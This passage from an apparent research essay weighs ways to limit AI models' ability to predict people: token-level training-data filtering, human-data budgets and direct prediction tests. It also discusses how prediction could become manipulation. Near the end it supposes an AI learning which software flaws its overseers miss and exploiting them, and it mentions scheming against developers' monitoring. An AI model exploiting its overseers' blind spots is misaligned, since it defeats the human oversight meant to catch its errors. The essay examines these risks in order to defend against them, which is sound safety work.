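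In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the text used to train language models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing individual tokens worked better than removing whole documents. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly worse than an unfiltered model on biology, but no worse on other subjects. Filtering was more effective for larger models.

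However, when Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some of the tokens, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Removing more text than necessary can compensate for these errors, but it makes the model worse at other things.

They also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from occasional French phrases in its English training documents. They warn that very capable models might learn a forbidden subject from the few samples a filter misses. Information about human behaviour would be much harder to remove than French, because nearly every document shows what somebody chose to write.

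A narrower filter may be more practical. Rathi and Radford suggest removing text about how developers test and monitor AIs, which might make it harder for an AI to scheme against developers. They expect their results to extend to this case but haven't tested it.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that filtering training data kept language models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning much about biological threats, without harming their other abilities. Other researchers had less success when they filtered out toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Predicting people is an ability, not a tendency, but almost every document contains relevant information, so filtering may work less well for it than for biology.

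The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in their prompts, which is another reason to apply a budget during use.

A model can also gain some ability in one subject from data on others. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models of different sizes predicted the effects of mutations after viral proteins were removed from their training data. On viral proteins, the filtered models gained 36% as much from greater size as unfiltered models did (interval 13% to 60%), presumably because they had learned something useful from other proteins. Similarly, a human-blind strategist predicts many human moves because people often play good moves.

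Researchers disagree about whether the effects of filtering a model's training data last. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models were slow to relearn the missing subject, while Maiwald and colleagues conclude that the effects don't last once someone has the relevant data. In *DETER* (2026), a filtered model with about a billion parameters caught up with an unfiltered one at predicting medical articles after training on about 100,000 tokens of them, roughly the length of a novel. These experiments used different subjects, models and tests, which may explain part of the disagreement.

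*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the slow relearning in *Deep Ignorance* doesn't show that filtering provides lasting protection. It also proves that a model can contain no information from the removed data and still relearn the subject quickly. If the same is true of human behaviour, an AI trained on no human data could know nothing about people and still need very little data to learn to predict them.

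Researchers also don't know how much an AI could learn about a forbidden subject from apparently harmless data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with how much data this learning would require and how the answer changes with model size.

### Zero or a small allowance

A budget has the advantage that developers can set it before an AI can predict people at all, whereas they can't test an AI until they have trained it. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether to use human models, because a system should model people either very well or not at all.

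A limit of zero human data is the clearest, because zero is the same whether the data is counted in games, decisions, people or bits. Any human record is then a violation, so an inspector doesn't have to argue about whether 10,000 decisions are too many.

A small allowance is much harder to justify, because a model often learns the most from its first data. Under the *k*/(2*n*) rule, cutting the data for a one-parameter model from 1,000 choices to 100 raises its log loss by only 0.0045 nats. In the driving experiments, 30 minutes of human data reduced at-fault collisions about as much as 30 hours did. An allowance small enough to prevent this learning would be nearly zero.

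The right cap would also fall as methods improved. In 2022, a cap of 1,000 games per person might have looked safe, because researchers needed about 5,000 to improve their predictions of one chess player. By 2025 they needed about 20, so the requirement had halved every four and a half months on average. The trend may not continue, but someone who set a cap in 2022 would have had no good way to foresee the drop.

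Even a limit of zero human data can fail if someone later gives the AI a model that has already learned about people. The smallest version of Maia-3, which learned from millions of human games, takes up only about 10 megabytes at two bytes per parameter. A restricted AI combined with this network would benefit from those games without receiving any of them. An AI with internet access might find such a model itself. The effectiveness of the limit therefore depends on controls over what the AI can receive after training.

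### Testing prediction directly

Developers could limit how well an AI predicts people instead of how much human data it gets. They could compare it with a strategic AI trained without human data, testing both on human decisions that neither had seen. In chess, if the AI trained without human data predicted about 41% of human moves in 10,000 test positions, the standard error would be about half a percentage point. An AI that scored 44% would almost certainly have learned something the other hadn't, though some of what it learned could be how to play better chess.

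A test like this can detect the effects of human data from any source, including sources a budget would miss. It also doesn't require deciding how many games count as much as one interview.

The developers should also measure how quickly the AI learns. They could give a copy of it 100 human decisions, then 1,000, and repeat the test each time. An AI that predicts people badly at first but improves rapidly with 100 examples may not be much safer than one that already predicts them well.

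The main weakness of testing is that it covers only the tasks tested. A developer who tested Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations only on the economic games would have missed most of what the model had learned about those people. In chess, a test on tournament players would miss most of the advantage human data gives in predicting weak online players.

Averages can also hide large differences. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out viral proteins, one family of viruses accounted for most of the decline in the largest model's predictions about mutations, while two other families showed almost no effect. Filtering out human behaviour might similarly stop an AI from predicting how people play games but barely affect its predictions of how they check computer code.

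O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that attacks like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave, because someone else might find a better way to extract the unwanted knowledge. Similarly, an AI that scores low on a prediction test may still be able to predict people, although a high score shows that it can. Tests are therefore more useful for checking whether a budget has failed than for replacing it. If an AI that is supposed to have no human data beats the strategist by a wide margin, its developers should check whether human data leaked into it.

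### From predicting moves to manipulating people

An AI that can predict someone's next chess move can't necessarily influence that person. To manipulate someone, it would have to compare how they would respond to several possible actions, including ones nobody has tried on them. It might also have to plan many steps ahead, which can be difficult even for a model that predicts single choices well, as Centaur's simulations showed. And it would need a way to affect the person and a goal that manipulating them would serve.

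Exploiting mistakes can take much less data. Suppose a chess program can either play a solid move that wins 60% of the time or set a trap. The trap wins 95% of the time if the opponent falls for it and 45% if not, so setting it is better if the chance that the opponent falls for it is above 30%. A program that expects perfect replies would never set the trap. But if the program has seen 100 similar players face it and 40 of them fell for it, the true rate is probably between 30% and 50%, and setting the trap is a good bet. The program doesn't need to know anything about this opponent or predict their other moves.

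The same reasoning applies to overseers. If an AI learned that reviewers miss a certain kind of software flaw 40% of the time, it could exploit this even if it predicted everything else about them badly. Low average accuracy at predicting people is therefore weak evidence that an AI is safe. A better test would measure whether the AI can predict which errors its own overseers will miss.

High accuracy in one domain can be a misleading guide to how well an AI predicts people in others. Maia-3 predicts 57% of human moves in blitz chess, but its training games contain almost no information about how people respond to an argument, a threat or a lie.
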